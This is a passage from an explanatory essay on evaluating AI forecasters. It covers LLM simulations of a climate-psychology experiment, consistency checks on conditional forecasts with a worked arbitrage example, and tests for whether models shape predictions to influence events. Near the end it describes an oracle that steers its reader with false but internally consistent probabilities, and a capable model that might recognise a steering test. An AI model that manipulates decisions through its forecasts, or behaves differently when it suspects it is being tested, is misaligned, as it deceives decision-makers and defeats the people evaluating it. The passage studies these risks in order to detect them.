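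Li and Ji tested three small language models on data from a climate psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. The models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action on a scale of 0 to 100. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as two ordinary regression models, which were off by 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10.

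Choosing the prompt that gives the most realistic simulations could make predictions of an intervention's effect less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts by simulating people who had received no intervention, as a developer would have to do before any trial. Showing the model real answers from similar people gave the most realistic simulations, but it increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

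The models did worst on behaviour, which officials usually care about most. The correlation between climate beliefs and actions was 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, so the model seems to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

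These models were weak by 2026 standards, and they simulated individuals, whereas Vivalt asked stronger models for the effect itself. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they do affect how to read *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025). That paper trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, the model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training. This measures realism, so it doesn't establish that the model got better at predicting effects.

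### Do the answers fit together?

An evaluator can also test conditional forecasts before anything happens, by checking whether they are consistent with the forecaster's other answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them is the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

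Suppose an oracle gives a 40% chance that officials will close schools, and a 30% chance of high deaths if they do. It must then give a 12% chance of both. If it gives 20% instead, a trader who can bet at those odds is certain to make money. Using contracts that pay $1, she sells "both" for 20 cents, buys "high deaths given closure" for 30 cents (refunded if schools stay open), and buys three-tenths of a contract on closure for 12 cents. Her net payment is 22 cents.

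| What happens | She pays on "both" | She gets from the conditional bet | She gets from the closure bet | Profit after the 22 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools close, deaths high | 100 | 100 | 30 | 8 |
| Schools close, deaths not high | 0 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Schools stay open | 0 | 30 (refund) | 0 | 8 |

Her profit is always 8 cents, the gap between 20% and 12%. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit, though their prices shift as the trader buys. Another of their checks requires the forecasts for closing and not closing schools, weighted by the chance of each, to average to the unconditional forecast.

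Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers became known after the models were trained. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal for questions that will take years to resolve, and they released 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. But adjusting a model's answers to satisfy some checks didn't improve its results on the other checks or its accuracy on real outcomes.

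Consistency checks offer little protection against an oracle that steers its reader, because an oracle can pass every check by making its other answers match a false one. In the two-action example, the oracle reports a 20% chance of success for action 1 when the true chance is 50%. If it predicts that the reader will take that action 1% of the time, the true chance that she takes it and succeeds is 0.5%, but the oracle can report 0.2%, which is consistent with its false 20%.

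The rule also covers only what we would observe, not the effects of interventions. In the earlier school example, officials closed schools in half of all waves, and deaths were high in 46% of those, so the chance of both was 23%. If an evaluator used the correct interventional answer of 30% instead of 46%, the formula would give 15%, and an oracle that was right about everything would fail.

### Do real models shape their predictions to influence events?

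Predictors learned to steer in the toy experiments by Krueger and Hudson, but the tests of current models don't show whether they would do the same. Vivalt's models made their forecasts after the economists had already run the trials, so no answer could affect which treatment people received. A model that would steer a minister could therefore have scored the same as one that never would.

Trials with several treatments could provide a more direct test. A researcher could tell a model in one conversation that a funder will run only the treatment the model rates highest, and in another that the funder will run them all. If the model rated the less predictable treatments lower only when it believed its answer would decide which treatment was run, that would be evidence of steering, and the results of the full trial would show which set of forecasts was wrong. Finding no difference would be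 weaker evidence of honesty, because a capable model might recognise the test.
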